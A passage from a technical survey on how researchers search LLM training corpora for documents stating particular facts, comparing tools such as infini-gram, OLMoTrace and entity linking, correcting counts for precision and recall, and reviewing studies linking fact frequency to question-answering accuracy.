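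On the 1.4 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, 95 percent of test searches took less than 0.28 seconds. The index takes up 21.6 terabytes, about twice as much as infini-gram's for the same text. Queries can have at most 12 tokens. Because the program compares individual words, it can't match "U.S." with "United States", and it wouldn't match "Dante" with "the author of the *Divine Comedy*".

A similar phrase may also state a different fact, which is a more awkward problem for factual questions. For the query "olympics gold medalist", the program gave "olympics silver medalist" a higher score than "olympic gold medallist". City names also tend to have similar vectors, so a search for "Dante was born in Florence" might return "Dante was born in Ravenna". A person or another program has to check the matches before counting them.

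Yoneda and colleagues tested how much soft matching adds when searching FineWeb-Edu for leaked benchmark questions. An exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and soft matching flagged another 36. They checked the 36 by hand and found that 29 were real leaks. Eleven of these were the same problem with different numbers, and most of the others differed in small details such as commas. The gain was modest, but benchmark questions often spread as copies. Facts about Dante appear in many more wordings, so soft matching could help more in finding them, though it would still miss sentences with a different structure.

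### Embedding search

Embedding search can find matches that differ more from the original wording. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a single vector, and the search returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. In principle, it can match "Florence, where Dante was born" with "the poet came into the world in the city on the Arno". It can also find semantic duplicates of test questions, which have the same content as the questions but share few words with them.

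A suffix array requires only sorting, but here every token in the corpus has to pass through the encoder. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, use an encoder with 300 million parameters. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so for the 4.6 trillion tokens that OLMo 2 32B was trained on, counting each text once, an encoder of that size would need

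2 × 300 million × 4.6 trillion ≈ 2.8 × 10²¹ operations

That is between 1 and 2 percent of the computing needed to pretrain OLMo 2 7B. Gurioli and colleagues use vectors of 1,024 numbers. At four bytes per number, one vector for each of the 3.2 billion documents would take about 13 terabytes, and one for each passage would take more. Once the vectors exist, searching is fast because an approximate method can find close matches without comparing the query with every vector.

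Researchers can use less computing power by embedding only part of a corpus, such as its encyclopedia articles or the documents that a less demanding search has already found. Gurioli and colleagues worked with 10 million pieces of code. Their system first finds 100 candidates by vector, then ranks them by the short sequences of characters they share with the query. It can find the source of a piece of code even after someone has renamed the variables, which an exact search would miss. They point out that finding similar code does not establish that a model memorised it.

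Embedding search is a poor way to count matches. It returns the passages closest to the query even if none of them is relevant, so the number of matches depends on a similarity cut-off that the researcher has to choose. A vector also describes the general subject of a passage better than its details, so a search for Dante's birthplace could rank an account of his exile from Florence as high as one of his birth there.

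### Starting from the model's answer

OLMoTrace works in the opposite direction. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, designed it to take a model's response and find the parts that appear word for word in the training text. It does this in five steps:

1. For each position in the response, it finds the longest run of tokens that also appears in the training text. It rejects runs that cross the end of a sentence or cut a word in half, and drops any run that lies inside a longer one.
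2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps those with the lowest results, which are mostly long runs with unusual words. The number it keeps is 5 percent of the number of tokens in the response, or 23 for a response of 458 tokens.
3. It retrieves up to 10 documents for each run.
4. It merges runs that overlap and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by BM25, using the user's prompt and the response as the query.

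The first step is fast because a suffix array needs only one search to find the longest match starting at each position in the response, with no need to try every possible length. Suppose the response is "abc" and the text is "aabaca". The string "abc" does not occur in the text, but a binary search still finds where it would go in the sorted list of the text's suffixes, between "abaca" and "aca". The longest match must be with one of these two neighbours, and here it is "ab". In a test with 98 conversations, finding the matches and retrieving the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds per response.

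In one example, an OLMo model stated that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace found the same words in the training text, and the user could open the documents and follow links to the original web pages. Some matches are less helpful. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the relevance of the documents from 0 to 3, the top-ranked document averaged 1.82.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of the model's response, or as evidence that the response is true. OLMoTrace compares texts after the model has answered and measures nothing inside the model. The model could have learned about the Space Needle from a page with different wording, and a common phrase can match documents that had no particular effect on the response. Liu and colleagues chose exact matches because they assumed that documents containing them are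 likely to have been influential. Methods that estimate influence directly need too much computing for trillions of tokens. Counterfactual retraining, which means retraining the model without the documents, would be a proper test of cause but would need even more computing.

For factual questions, OLMoTrace works best if the model answers in a full sentence. A one-word answer such as "Florence" matches an enormous number of documents, most of them irrelevant. The tool also can't help when the model gives a wrong answer or none, because the response doesn't contain the correct answer.

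Its indexes cover the later training stages as well as pretraining, which makes them useful for other searches. The one for OLMo 2 13B contains 4,611 billion tokens, and infini-gram has a separate index of the pretraining text, OLMo-mix-1124, with 4,575 billion. Subtracting a phrase's count in the second index from its count in the first gives the number of times it appears in the remaining 35 billion tokens, which come from midtraining and later fine-tuning. The result leaves out midtraining sources that were already in the pretraining mix, because Liu and colleagues indexed those only once.

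### Choosing a tool

| Question | Suitable tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How often does this exact phrase appear? | infini-gram or infini-gram mini | Misses other wordings, capitals and spacing |
| How many documents mention both names? | An inverted index, as in WIMBD | Many documents won't state the fact |
| How often are two names close together? | infini-gram with AND | Samples frequent names, so it can return a false zero |
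| Does a slightly different version of this phrase appear? | SoftMatcha 2 | Can match a sentence that gives another answer |
| Does any passage state this in other words? | BM25, then embedding search on part of the corpus | Finds passages on the same subject; gives no reliable count |
| Which training documents share wording with this response? | OLMoTrace | Cannot show that a document caused the response |
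| How often had the model read both names by a certain step? | BatchSearch | Needs the training order and a pass through the data |

Some of these tools are available online, but only for certain corpora. In June 2026, infini-gram's manual listed 13 indexes, including ones for the Pile and OLMo 2's training text but none for OLMo 3. Indexing OLMo 3's 5.93-trillion-token mix would take about 42 terabytes with infini-gram, or perhaps a quarter of that with infini-gram mini. Ai2 (2026) reported in its August newsletter that a Stony Brook University group was using infini-gram to trace the language of books suspected of being written by AI.

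Indexes can also disappear. infini-gram's *CHANGELOG* (2024) announced the retirement of its index of Dolma 1.6 in favour of version 1.7. By 2026 the service offered only a small sample of version 1.6. Anyone who wants to search all of version 1.6 would have to build an index, and a count from version 1.7 only approximates the count in version 1.6.

infini-gram mini's manual listed ten indexes in July 2026, and users can download them, so they don't depend on the online service. They cover the Pile, DCLM-baseline and seven collections of web pages gathered between January and July 2025. Those seven are more recent than OLMo 2's pretraining mix, which dates from November 2024, so a match in them does not show that the model was trained on the text.

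OLMoTrace is probably still available on the Ai2 Playground, a website for trying Ai2's models. Ai2 (2025) listed it among the site's features in December 2025, and the site was still gaining new tools in August 2026. The SoftMatcha 2 project had an online demo in March 2026, but its English corpus has only about 100 billion tokens. To use SoftMatcha 2 or WIMBD on a particular model's complete training text, researchers can download the code and build the index themselves.

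## Turning a factual question into a query and judging the hits

Any search for Dante's birthplace will return some documents that don't state it and miss some that do. Precision is the share of the hits that are answer-bearing. Recall is the share of all the answer-bearing documents in the corpus that the search found. A researcher who knows both can correct a raw count:

answer-bearing documents ≈ hits × precision ÷ recall

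Low precision makes a fact look more common than it is, and low recall can make it look absent. Researchers can estimate precision by reading a sample of the hits. Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on documents that the search missed. Unlike facts, skills such as arithmetic need other kinds of query because no single passage states them.

### Counting documents that name both entities

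Kandpal and colleagues used entity linking, which maps names in a text to unique identifiers. A document that calls the poet "Alighieri" then counts as a mention of Dante, while one about a different Dante should not. Their procedure has five steps:

1. They ran an entity linker, DBpedia Spotlight, on every document in five corpora, including the Pile, and recorded which documents mention each entity. This took about three weeks for 2.1 terabytes of text on a machine with 128 processor cores.
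2. They ran the linker on each question together with all its accepted answers, because it was more accurate with the extra words.
3. They took the most common entity among the accepted answers as the answer entity. For Dante, "Florence" and "City of Florence" both refer to Florence, so it beats "Italy".
4. From the entities in the question, they chose the one that appears with the answer entity in the most documents.
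5. They counted the documents that mention both.

Step 4 can choose the wrong entity. One of their examples asks which New York building designed by William Van Alen was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. The answer is the Chrysler Building. If the linker recognises both Van Alen and New York, the rule will probably choose New York, because far more documents mention it together with the Chrysler Building. The count would then include travel guides that never mention Van Alen.

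To check the hits, Kandpal and colleagues took 300 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and read one randomly chosen document for each. They found that 33 percent of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27 percent contained some relevant information, such as that Van Alen designed the Chrysler Building but not that it was the tallest brick building. They add the two groups together and report a precision of about 60 percent. The stricter 33 percent is the right figure for counting answer-bearing documents. If a question has 50 hits, the estimate is

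50 × 0.33 ≈ 17 answer-bearing documents

With a sample of 300, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, which gives a range of 14 to 19. The range is not corrected for recall, which the audit did not measure.

The correction works better for a group of questions than for one. Because the audit used one document per question, 33 percent is an average across questions, and the precision for a particular question could be close to zero or 100 percent. The correction is especially uncertain when a question has few hits. If a question has three hits and each has an independent 33 percent chance of stating the answer, there is a 30 percent chance that none of them does.

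This method was not built to show that a fact is absent. Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question with a count of zero because they thought the linker had probably made a mistake. They also discarded questions if the linker found no entity in the question or in the answer. These exclusions aren't a problem for studying how accuracy changes with the count, but they mean the method can't produce a list of unsupported questions.

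### Retrieving 100 documents and judging them

Gu and colleagues check what the text around the answer says. For each question, they:

1. enter the question into a BM25 search of FineWeb-Edu and keep the 100 highest-ranked documents
2. convert the text to lower case and look for an accepted answer as a string in each document
3. take the 256 words before the match and the 256 words after it, and ask a language model, Qwen3-8B, whether this passage answers the question.

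A question counts as supported if at least one document passes all three steps. This test was applied to Natural Questions and to SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages.

| | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 3,610 | 10,570 |
| Answer string found in a retrieved document | 73.9% | 78.9% |
| Supported after the language model's check | 66.2% | 70.9% |

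The language model rejected every match for about one in ten of the questions that had passed the string match. In one example, the question is who Justin Bieber's song "Love Yourself" is about and the expected answer is Rihanna, but the search found a passage about Icelandic artists that mentions her only as someone they had worked with. The model may have rejected a much larger share of individual documents, because one good document is enough for a question to count as supported.

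Gu and colleagues attribute the higher rate for SQuAD to the large amount of Wikipedia content in FineWeb-Edu. Part of the difference may come from the search method. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) points out that people wrote the SQuAD questions after seeing the passage, so the questions share many words with it, which makes the passage easier for BM25 to find. The Natural Questions are queries that people typed into Google without seeing a passage first.

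The string match can also discard good documents. Suppose the question is when anyone was last on the Moon, and the answer is "December 1972". A document that says the last astronauts left the Moon on "December 14, 1972" does not contain that string. The language model checks only documents that pass the string match, so it can reject false matches but would never receive this document unless another accepted answer matched.

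### What the limit of 100 documents can miss

The limit means that no question can have more than 100 verified documents, and Gu and colleagues put all questions with more than 50 in one group. A fact that appears in 100 documents therefore looks the same as one that appears in 100,000.

For other facts, the documents that contain the answer may rank too low. The query contains only the question, so a document has to share words with the question to rank well. For example, Gu and colleagues classed the question of who sang "I ran all the way home" (the Impalas) as unsupported. Nearly all the words in this query are common, so a page about the Impalas could rank below hundreds of documents about people running home.

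There is some evidence that many documents lie beyond the 100-result limit. castorini's *NanoKnow-Fineweb-Edu-Index*, the page for the published search index, gives a recall of 0.3283 at 20 documents for Natural Questions. On average, the top 20 results contain about a third of the documents that Gu and colleagues verified, and ranks 21 to 100 contain the rest. Each of the first 20 ranks therefore holds an average of about 1.6 percent of the verified documents, and each of the next 80 about 0.8 percent. This slow decline suggests that more such documents lie below rank 100.

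This affects counts more than whether a question is supported, because support takes only one document. But a second search method can change that result too. In *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021) searched Wikipedia, split into 100-word passages. The top 100 BM25 results contained an answer string for 78.3 percent of Natural Questions. Combining BM25 with an embedding search raised this to 88.6 percent, so BM25 alone had missed a match for at least one question in ten. The two methods shared only about 10 of their top 100 passages for Natural Questions. For SQuAD the gain was smaller, from 81.8 to 84.4 percent. Some of the extra matches were probably coincidental, since Ma and colleagues checked only for the string. Even so, some of the Natural Questions that Gu and colleagues call unsupported may well have answers in FineWeb-Edu.

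A fixed limit also becomes less reliable as the corpus grows. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) describes this problem in TREC, a long-running series of tests for search engines. Assessors read only the top-ranked documents from several search engines and treat the rest as irrelevant. This works on larger collections only if they read more documents.

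Gu and colleagues tested their labels by giving the unsupported questions to a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters. It answered 0.8 percent correctly on Natural Questions and 1.5 percent on SQuAD. These scores are consistent with the answers being absent from the corpus, but a small model would also score badly if the answers were present but rare.

### A search designed to show absence

Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, needed questions whose answers really were missing from the corpus. They wanted to test whether a Pythia model could learn to reply "I don't know" to those questions and answer the others. They used TriviaQA and the deduplicated Pile, and their search works like this:

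1. GPT-4o-mini picks out the entities in the question as keywords.
2. Elasticsearch finds the documents that contain the keywords and an accepted answer.
3. Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads up to 100 of these documents. If it finds the answer in any of them, the question is supported.
4. If it rejects all 100 and there are more documents to read, the researchers drop the question. This happened to less than 1 percent of questions.
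5. If it has rejected every document, an embedding search finds the ten documents closest to the question. The question is unsupported only if the model rejects these as well.

Step 4 prevents a question from being marked unsupported just because the model stopped reading. The query also includes the answer, so documents that cover the right subject but never mention the answer don't use up places in the top 100. Only 594 of the 11,266 test questions (about 5 percent) were unsupported, compared with 34 and 29 percent for Gu and colleagues. The questions and corpora were different, but the more thorough search probably explains part of the gap.

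Literal keyword search can miss relevant documents that use different wording. In one of the examples that Kusuma and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, the keywords for a question about an Andrew Lloyd Webber musical are "Lloyd Webber" and "10th December 1993". A document with the date "December 10, 1993" doesn't contain the second keyword, so only the embedding search could find it.

The other weak point is that one wrong "yes" makes a question supported. If a language model wrongly accepts 2 percent of irrelevant documents, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 50 irrelevant documents is

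1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 percent

The rule therefore makes "unsupported" more trustworthy and "supported" less so. Ten students judged 700 of the question-and-document pairs by hand and agreed with the language model on 82.8 percent. When two students judged the same pair, they agreed 89.5 percent of the time, so some of these cases are difficult for people too.

### Recognising an entity under other names

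In its Wikipedia article, the American football player Josh Allen plays for the Buffalo Bills, which the text also calls "Buffalo" and "the team". Elsewhere in the article, "Buffalo" means the city. Gottesman and colleagues combined three sources of information to label such mentions in LMEnt's corpus:

- Hyperlinks are the most reliable source because Wikipedia's editors add them by hand, but editors usually link only the first mention in an article.
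- Entity linking compares the words around a name with descriptions of the possible entities. It identified one "Buffalo" in the Allen article as the city, with a confidence of 0.98.
- Coreference resolution groups expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "the Bills" and "the team". If hyperlinks or entity linking have identified one member of the group, the others can take the same identifier.

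A search for the football team's identifier then returns every chunk of text that has a hyperlink to the team or a score of at least 0.6 from one of the other two sources. Gottesman and colleagues also checked 112 mentions by hand and found three errors. In one, the system confused a musical work with an Ingmar Bergman film of the same name.

LMEnt compares its search with string searches for 1,000 entities, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge up to 100 chunks per entity from each method. LMEnt's search found more correct chunks for 66.3 to 80.4 percent of entities, depending on the string search. Its precision stayed above 97 percent as the number of retrieved chunks grew. Precision fell to 84 percent for a case-sensitive search for the entity's main name, and to 27 percent for a search that ignored capitalization and included aliases.

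Adding aliases, which researchers often do to find more documents, made both the case-sensitive and the case-insensitive search worse here. The alias list for Buffalo, New York, included "The Queen City", which is also a nickname for Cincinnati, and "City of Light", which usually means Paris.

The 97 percent cannot be compared with the 33 percent that Kandpal and colleagues found, because Gottesman and colleagues measured whether a chunk mentions the right entity, while Kandpal and colleagues measured whether a document answers the question. Better entity linking removes some of the wrong documents, but someone still has to check whether the remaining ones state the fact.

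The method also takes a lot of compute. Labelling 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight H100 processors, and OLMo 2's pretraining mix is about 1,100 times larger. At the same speed, labelling that mix would take one H100 about 120 years. It is more practical to run a less compute-intensive search first and label only the documents it finds. Most web text lacks Wikipedia's hyperlinks, but in Gottesman and colleagues' tests, entity linking alone worked nearly as well as hyperlinks alone.

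### Writing the query

A good starting point is to search for the whole fact, including the answer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) searched the 365 million passages of C4, a corpus of web text, for 5,415 facts, each written as a statement. An automatic judge found that at least one of the top ten BM25 results stated the fact in 84.5 percent of cases. An embedding search did about as well, at 82.6 percent. The sample was probably a little easier than average, because it limited the number of facts that all the paper's models got wrong.

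Researchers need to test each alias separately. They can search for "Alighieri", "Firenze" and any other candidates, read 20 hits for each, and drop the aliases whose hits are mostly about something else. An ambiguous alias can still be useful if the query also requires a more specific word. For example, "Dante" is a common first name, but requiring "poet" nearby makes a hit much more likely to be about the right person. Accepted answers need the same care, because accepting "Italy" would add many documents that don't name the city.

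For dates, the simplest solution is to search for the year and let the judge check the day. A search for "Lloyd Webber" and "1993" finds "10 December 1993" and "December 10, 1993" but misses "10/12/93", so the query also needs the short form of the year. All-number dates are ambiguous, since 10/12 means December 10 in Britain and October 12 in the United States.

The same number can be written with different punctuation, units and rounding. The height of Mount Everest may appear as 8,849 metres, 8849 m or 29,032 feet, and older documents give 8,848 metres. A researcher has to decide before searching whether the older figure counts as the same fact. Searches for short numbers have to match whole words, because "12" is also part of "1912".

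To estimate recall, a researcher needs some answer-bearing documents that the query did not find. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) suggests a way to get them. It retrieved web pages that helped to answer benchmark questions, confirmed that training on these pages improved the model's scores, and then checked whether the pages were in the model's training corpus. A researcher could collect 50 such pages that are in the corpus and see how many the query finds. If it finds 35, recall is about 70 percent, and the estimate of 17 answer-bearing documents from 50 hits rises to about 24.

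### Checking the hits

The studies gave their judges very different amounts of text:

| Study | Judge | Text it reads | Check on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 256 words on each side of the answer | Asked a nanochat model the unsupported questions |
| Kusuma and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Whole documents, in parts of up to 30,000 words | 82.8% agreement with people |
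| Gottesman and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 130 characters around a mention | Performed as well as human annotators on 100 mentions |
| Chang and colleagues | T5 11B, trained to judge whether a text supports a statement | Three sentences at a time | 13% false positives, 11% false negatives |

A short window can leave out who a sentence is about. A biography may name Dante in the first line and say much later that "he was born in Florence", and a 130-character window holds only about 20 words. Gottesman and colleagues had this problem with the phrase "his Mexico City Policy", where the window didn't show that "his" meant Donald Trump's. Very long windows take longer to judge and may include other people's birthplaces. A window of a few hundred words, with the document's title added, is a reasonable compromise. If a document mentions Florence several times, the judge should see more than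 the first mention.

A person then has to read a random sample of the passages that the judge accepted and another of those it rejected. Chang and colleagues did this for 100 accepted and 100 rejected passages, without knowing which were which. Rejected passages matter because there are often so many of them. Suppose a judge with their error rates accepts 40 documents and rejects 160. If 13 percent of the accepted documents are wrong and 11 percent of the rejected ones do state the fact, the corrected count is

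40 × 0.87 + 160 × 0.11 ≈ 52

The judge's count of 40 was too low, even though it included some wrong documents. With samples of 100, each error rate has a margin of 6 or 7 percentage points, so the true figure could be about 10 higher or lower.

Slightly more than half of the judge's errors in Chang and colleagues' sample involved passages that implied a fact without quite stating it, as "the Florentine poet Dante" does. Researchers should decide how to treat such passages before they start reading and apply the same rule to every question.

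Researchers should also sample rare and common facts separately, because the error rates may differ. Famous names appear together for many reasons, so a hit for Dante and Florence may be less likely to state the poet's birthplace than a hit for an obscure poet and a village. When researchers publish a count, they should give the exact query, the window, the number of passages they read, and the numbers of false positives and false negatives they found. To judge a single question, they can read the best few passages themselves.

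## How closely counts track right answers: the long-tail findings

A model is more likely to answer a factual question correctly if its pretraining corpus has many documents that mention both the question's subject and its answer. Kandpal and colleagues showed this with questions from TriviaQA. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when the English part of its corpus had around 10 such documents, and more than 55 percent when it had around 10,000.

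They prompted the models without fine-tuning them. Each prompt contained four sample questions with answers, to show the model what kind of reply to give, followed by the test question. They scored the replies by exact match.

Accuracy rose steadily but slowly, gaining about 30 percentage points as the count rose a thousandfold. That is 10 points for each tenfold increase and 3 for each doubling, so counting errors have a fairly small effect. Only about a third of the documents stated the answer, which made the counts roughly three times too high, but this shifts the expected accuracy by only about 5 points. You can't tell from a count alone whether a model will get a particular fact right. BLOOM-176B answered correctly for a quarter of the facts with about 10 documents, but missed nearly half of those with 10,000.

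Accuracy also depends on the size of the model. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as BLOOM-560M, so a count that is high enough for one model may be far too low for another. The GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile and have up to 20 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, as did both families on Natural Questions. Kandpal and colleagues also found it in GPT-3, but they had to estimate the counts from a different corpus because OpenAI has not released GPT-3's training data.

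### Fame, difficulty and other explanations

Dante and Florence appear together in many documents partly because both are famous. A count of those documents might therefore track accuracy only because it reflects the fame of one of them, and not because the documents connect the two. To check this, Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents that mention the question's entity alone and those that mention the answer's entity alone. Accuracy rose with both counts across the whole set of questions. But among questions whose two entities appear together in fewer than five documents, neither count predicted accuracy. Florence's fame doesn't seem to help a model name the birthplace of an obscure Florentine poet. The test is limited because models answer few of these questions correctly, which leaves little variation for any count to explain.

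Questions about rare facts might also be harder. To check this, the researchers took questions from the Natural Questions data that five people had answered and compared each person's answer with the other four. People agreed most on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where models did worst. But these people had a Wikipedia article in front of them, so the comparison shows that the questions were clear and the answers easy to find. It doesn't test whether people could have remembered the facts.

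A second comparison is more convincing because it uses the models themselves. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models a 300-word Wikipedia passage containing the answer, the models did better on questions about rare facts than on those about common ones, just as people had. So the models could understand the questions about rare facts but had lacked the information to answer them. The researchers suggest these questions were easier because questions about obscure subjects tend to be simple and Wikipedia's articles on those subjects are shorter.

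Facts that are common in one of the five corpora searched are usually common in the others. When the TriviaQA questions were ranked by their counts in each corpus, the correlation between rankings was between 0.87 and 0.97 for every pair of corpora. A public corpus therefore gives a fair idea of which facts are rarer than others, even for a model whose own corpus is secret. But because a fact with many documents in the Pile is usually prominent everywhere, a correlation between counts and right answers can't show whether the documents themselves made the difference, and testing that requires changing the corpus.

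### Training a model again without the documents

Kandpal and colleagues did this with C4, a corpus of web text:

1. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on one pass through C4.
2. They sorted TriviaQA questions into bins by their number of relevant documents and picked 100 questions from each bin.
3. They deleted every relevant document for those questions, which removed about 30 percent of C4.
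4. They trained a second model from the beginning on what was left, again for one pass.
5. They compared the two models on the chosen questions.

Removing the documents that matched a few hundred questions eliminated nearly a third of the corpus's text, presumably because some pairs, such as a president and the United States, appear together in very many documents.

The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that originally had only a few, the two models scored about the same, because the first model rarely answered those correctly either. Both models were of the same type and were tested on the same questions, so this is good evidence that removing text caused the loss.

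It is less clear how much of the loss came from the missing documents. The second model trained for 30 percent fewer steps because its corpus was smaller, and it was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, but shorter training would affect those questions too. It could even produce a similar pattern, because accuracy has more room to fall on common questions, if the model answers half of them correctly, than on rare ones, if it answers only 5 percent. Training a third model on C4 with a random 30 percent deleted would have separated the two effects. The deleted documents are still the most likely main cause, since the drop on common facts was large and the general decline was small.

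The experiment also can't show which part of the deleted text mattered. Most of the documents mentioned both entities without stating the answer, so the second model lost a lot of other information about them too. And because the researchers removed all of a question's documents at once, they compared many documents with none. The correlation is still the only evidence on whether a model learns a fact better from 1,000 documents than from 100. The retraining shows almost nothing about rare facts. If an obscure poet's birthplace appears in three documents and neither model can name it, nobody can tell whether the first model learned anything from them.

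### A forecast from 2023

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts well. They took the Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, measured the accuracy of each BLOOM model on them, and fitted a straight line:

accuracy = *a* + *b* · log₁₀(number of parameters)

The line accounted for 98 percent of the variation between the models (R² = 0.98). When extended, it reached the accuracy of people, or of a strong system trained for question answering, at more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters.

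A close fit to a handful of models is weak evidence about models so much larger. The BLOOM models run from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, about two and a half powers of ten, and the forecast extends the line by almost seven more. At that distance, small changes in the slope change the forecast enormously. In their introduction, the researchers give one quadrillion parameters, a thousandth of the forecast size, as an example of the size needed for competitive accuracy. The human score was also a hard target, because people had the article to read and the models had to answer from memory.

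The forecast also held everything except model size fixed. All the BLOOM models learned from the same corpus and answered without writing out any reasoning first. Kandpal and colleagues thought that a corpus five times larger would help only a little, but that more passes over the data might help. They also showed that adding three retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs to the prompt improved accuracy, most of all on rare facts. The figure of 10¹⁸ is best read as a forecast for a larger BLOOM with nothing else changed, and developers did not go on to build models that way.

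Recent models do much better on obscure facts, with far fewer than a quintillion parameters. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched web pages that a common quality filter would discard for pages that disagree about a fact, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or August 27, 1910. They wrote 1,094 questions that each have at least two accepted answers. A model fails a question if it gives none of the accepted answers or includes a wrong one. With reasoning switched on but no access to documents, the strongest models failed only 2 to 3 percent of questions. One of these, Kimi-K3, has somewhat more than a trillion parameters. Among the fully released models, OLMo-3.1-32B failed 24 percent and OLMo-3-7B failed 57 percent.

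These results don't directly refute the forecast, because the test is different and in some ways easier. A model can avoid failing by giving just one of the accepted answers, and even the best models gave all of them only about half the time. The facts may also not be very rare. Pan and colleagues kept a question only if they could confirm each answer in an authoritative source such as Wikipedia, and a page that a filter removes can still be about someone as famous as Mother Teresa.

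Calderon and colleagues compared rare and popular facts more directly, using the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages in their test:

| Gemini-3-Pro | Facts from the least-viewed pages | Facts from the most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Can supply the fact when given the passage that leads up to it | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Of those, can answer questions about it directly | 63.3% | 84.6% |
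| Of those, can answer after intermediate reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

The second and third rows use a strict standard, because a model had to answer four questions about each fact, two of which asked for the subject instead of the answer. This model has stored nearly all of the rare facts, but it still has more trouble producing them than common ones. Reasoning before answering closes almost half of the gap, which could not have been predicted from a straight line through BLOOM's scores.

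Newer extrapolations give much smaller numbers. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, they fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

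*P* appears to be the number of parameters in billions, since the formula gives sensible scores only in that unit. *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, a public catalogue. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Unlike BLOOM's straight line, this curve flattens as scores approach their maximum.

The largest model Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic. The published coefficients give about 33 trillion, which again shows how imprecise such fits are when extrapolated this far. Both figures are tens of thousands of times smaller than a quintillion.

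This estimate is also poorly supported for rare facts. The researchers did not search any training corpus, and the number of works on a topic is only a stand-in for how often a particular reference appears in one. Listing ten good references is also harder when a topic has 32 works than when it has 1.2 million, even for someone who knows the field. The references that the models got right are better evidence that model size helps with rarer material. The median citation count of those papers was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

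### The same pattern in Pythia, nanochat and LMEnt

BLOOM has few public checkpoints, so the original study could not show when during training the link between counts and accuracy appears. Biderman and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA test on checkpoints of the deduplicated Pythia models. For each checkpoint, they counted the training sequences seen so far that contained all the main entities in a question and its answer. As training went on, accuracy improved mainly in the larger models.

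The link between counts and accuracy emerged in those larger models at step 65,000, after they had trained on 136 billion tokens, about two-thirds of their first pass through the corpus. So the link did not require a second pass through the same documents.

Gu and colleagues found a similar trend with their stricter counts, which include only verified documents. In nanochat models with 1.9 and 2.2 billion parameters, accuracy was more than twice as high on questions supported by more than 50 documents as on those supported by 1 to 5. The smallest models were an exception, but they got less than 1 percent of supported questions exactly right, which left little room for accuracy to vary with frequency.

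The 1.9-billion-parameter model, d32, did far better on supported questions than on the unsupported ones used to test the labels. These are its exact-match scores with no passage in the prompt:

| | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Supported questions | 19.6% | 11.4% |
| Unsupported questions | 0.8% | 1.5% |

The gap is in the expected direction and very large, but the method probably exaggerates it. The search and the scoring both rely on matching the same answer string. If the accepted answer has an unusual wording, the search is less likely to find it in the corpus, and the model is less likely to produce it word for word. When both matches fail, the question counts as unsupported and the model's answer as wrong, even if the model can give the correct answer in other words.

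A further result from Gu and colleagues suggests that this does happen. They gave d32 the original SQuAD passage, so that it no longer had to remember the answer. It still did better on supported questions, scoring 67.2 percent by exact match against 55.4 percent on the others. When another language model judged whether the answers were right, without requiring the same words, the scores were 73.6 and 68.8 percent, which cut the gap by more than half. A gap of a few points can't explain the difference between 11.4 and 1.5 percent, but researchers measuring the effect of support should not rely on exact match alone.

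The two studies disagree about how frequency affects accuracy when a model is given a passage containing the answer. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy then fell as the count rose, while Gu and colleagues found that it still rose, though less steeply than before. The difference may come from the passages. The GPT-Neo models were given a Wikipedia extract that people had linked to the question, and the nanochat models were given 200 words of a web page around the first match for the answer. A question with only one or two verified documents may have a poor passage, or a wrong one that the checking model let through. Nanochat may also combine the passage with what it learned in training, which is how Gu and colleagues interpret the result.

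LMEnt allows the most direct comparison of different ways to measure how common a fact is. Gottesman and colleagues tested their 1-billion-parameter model on PopQA and compared its accuracy with five measures:

- the number of chunks of training text that mention both the subject and the answer
- the number that mention the subject
- the number that mention the answer
- the Wikipedia page views of the subject
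- the Wikipedia page views of the answer.

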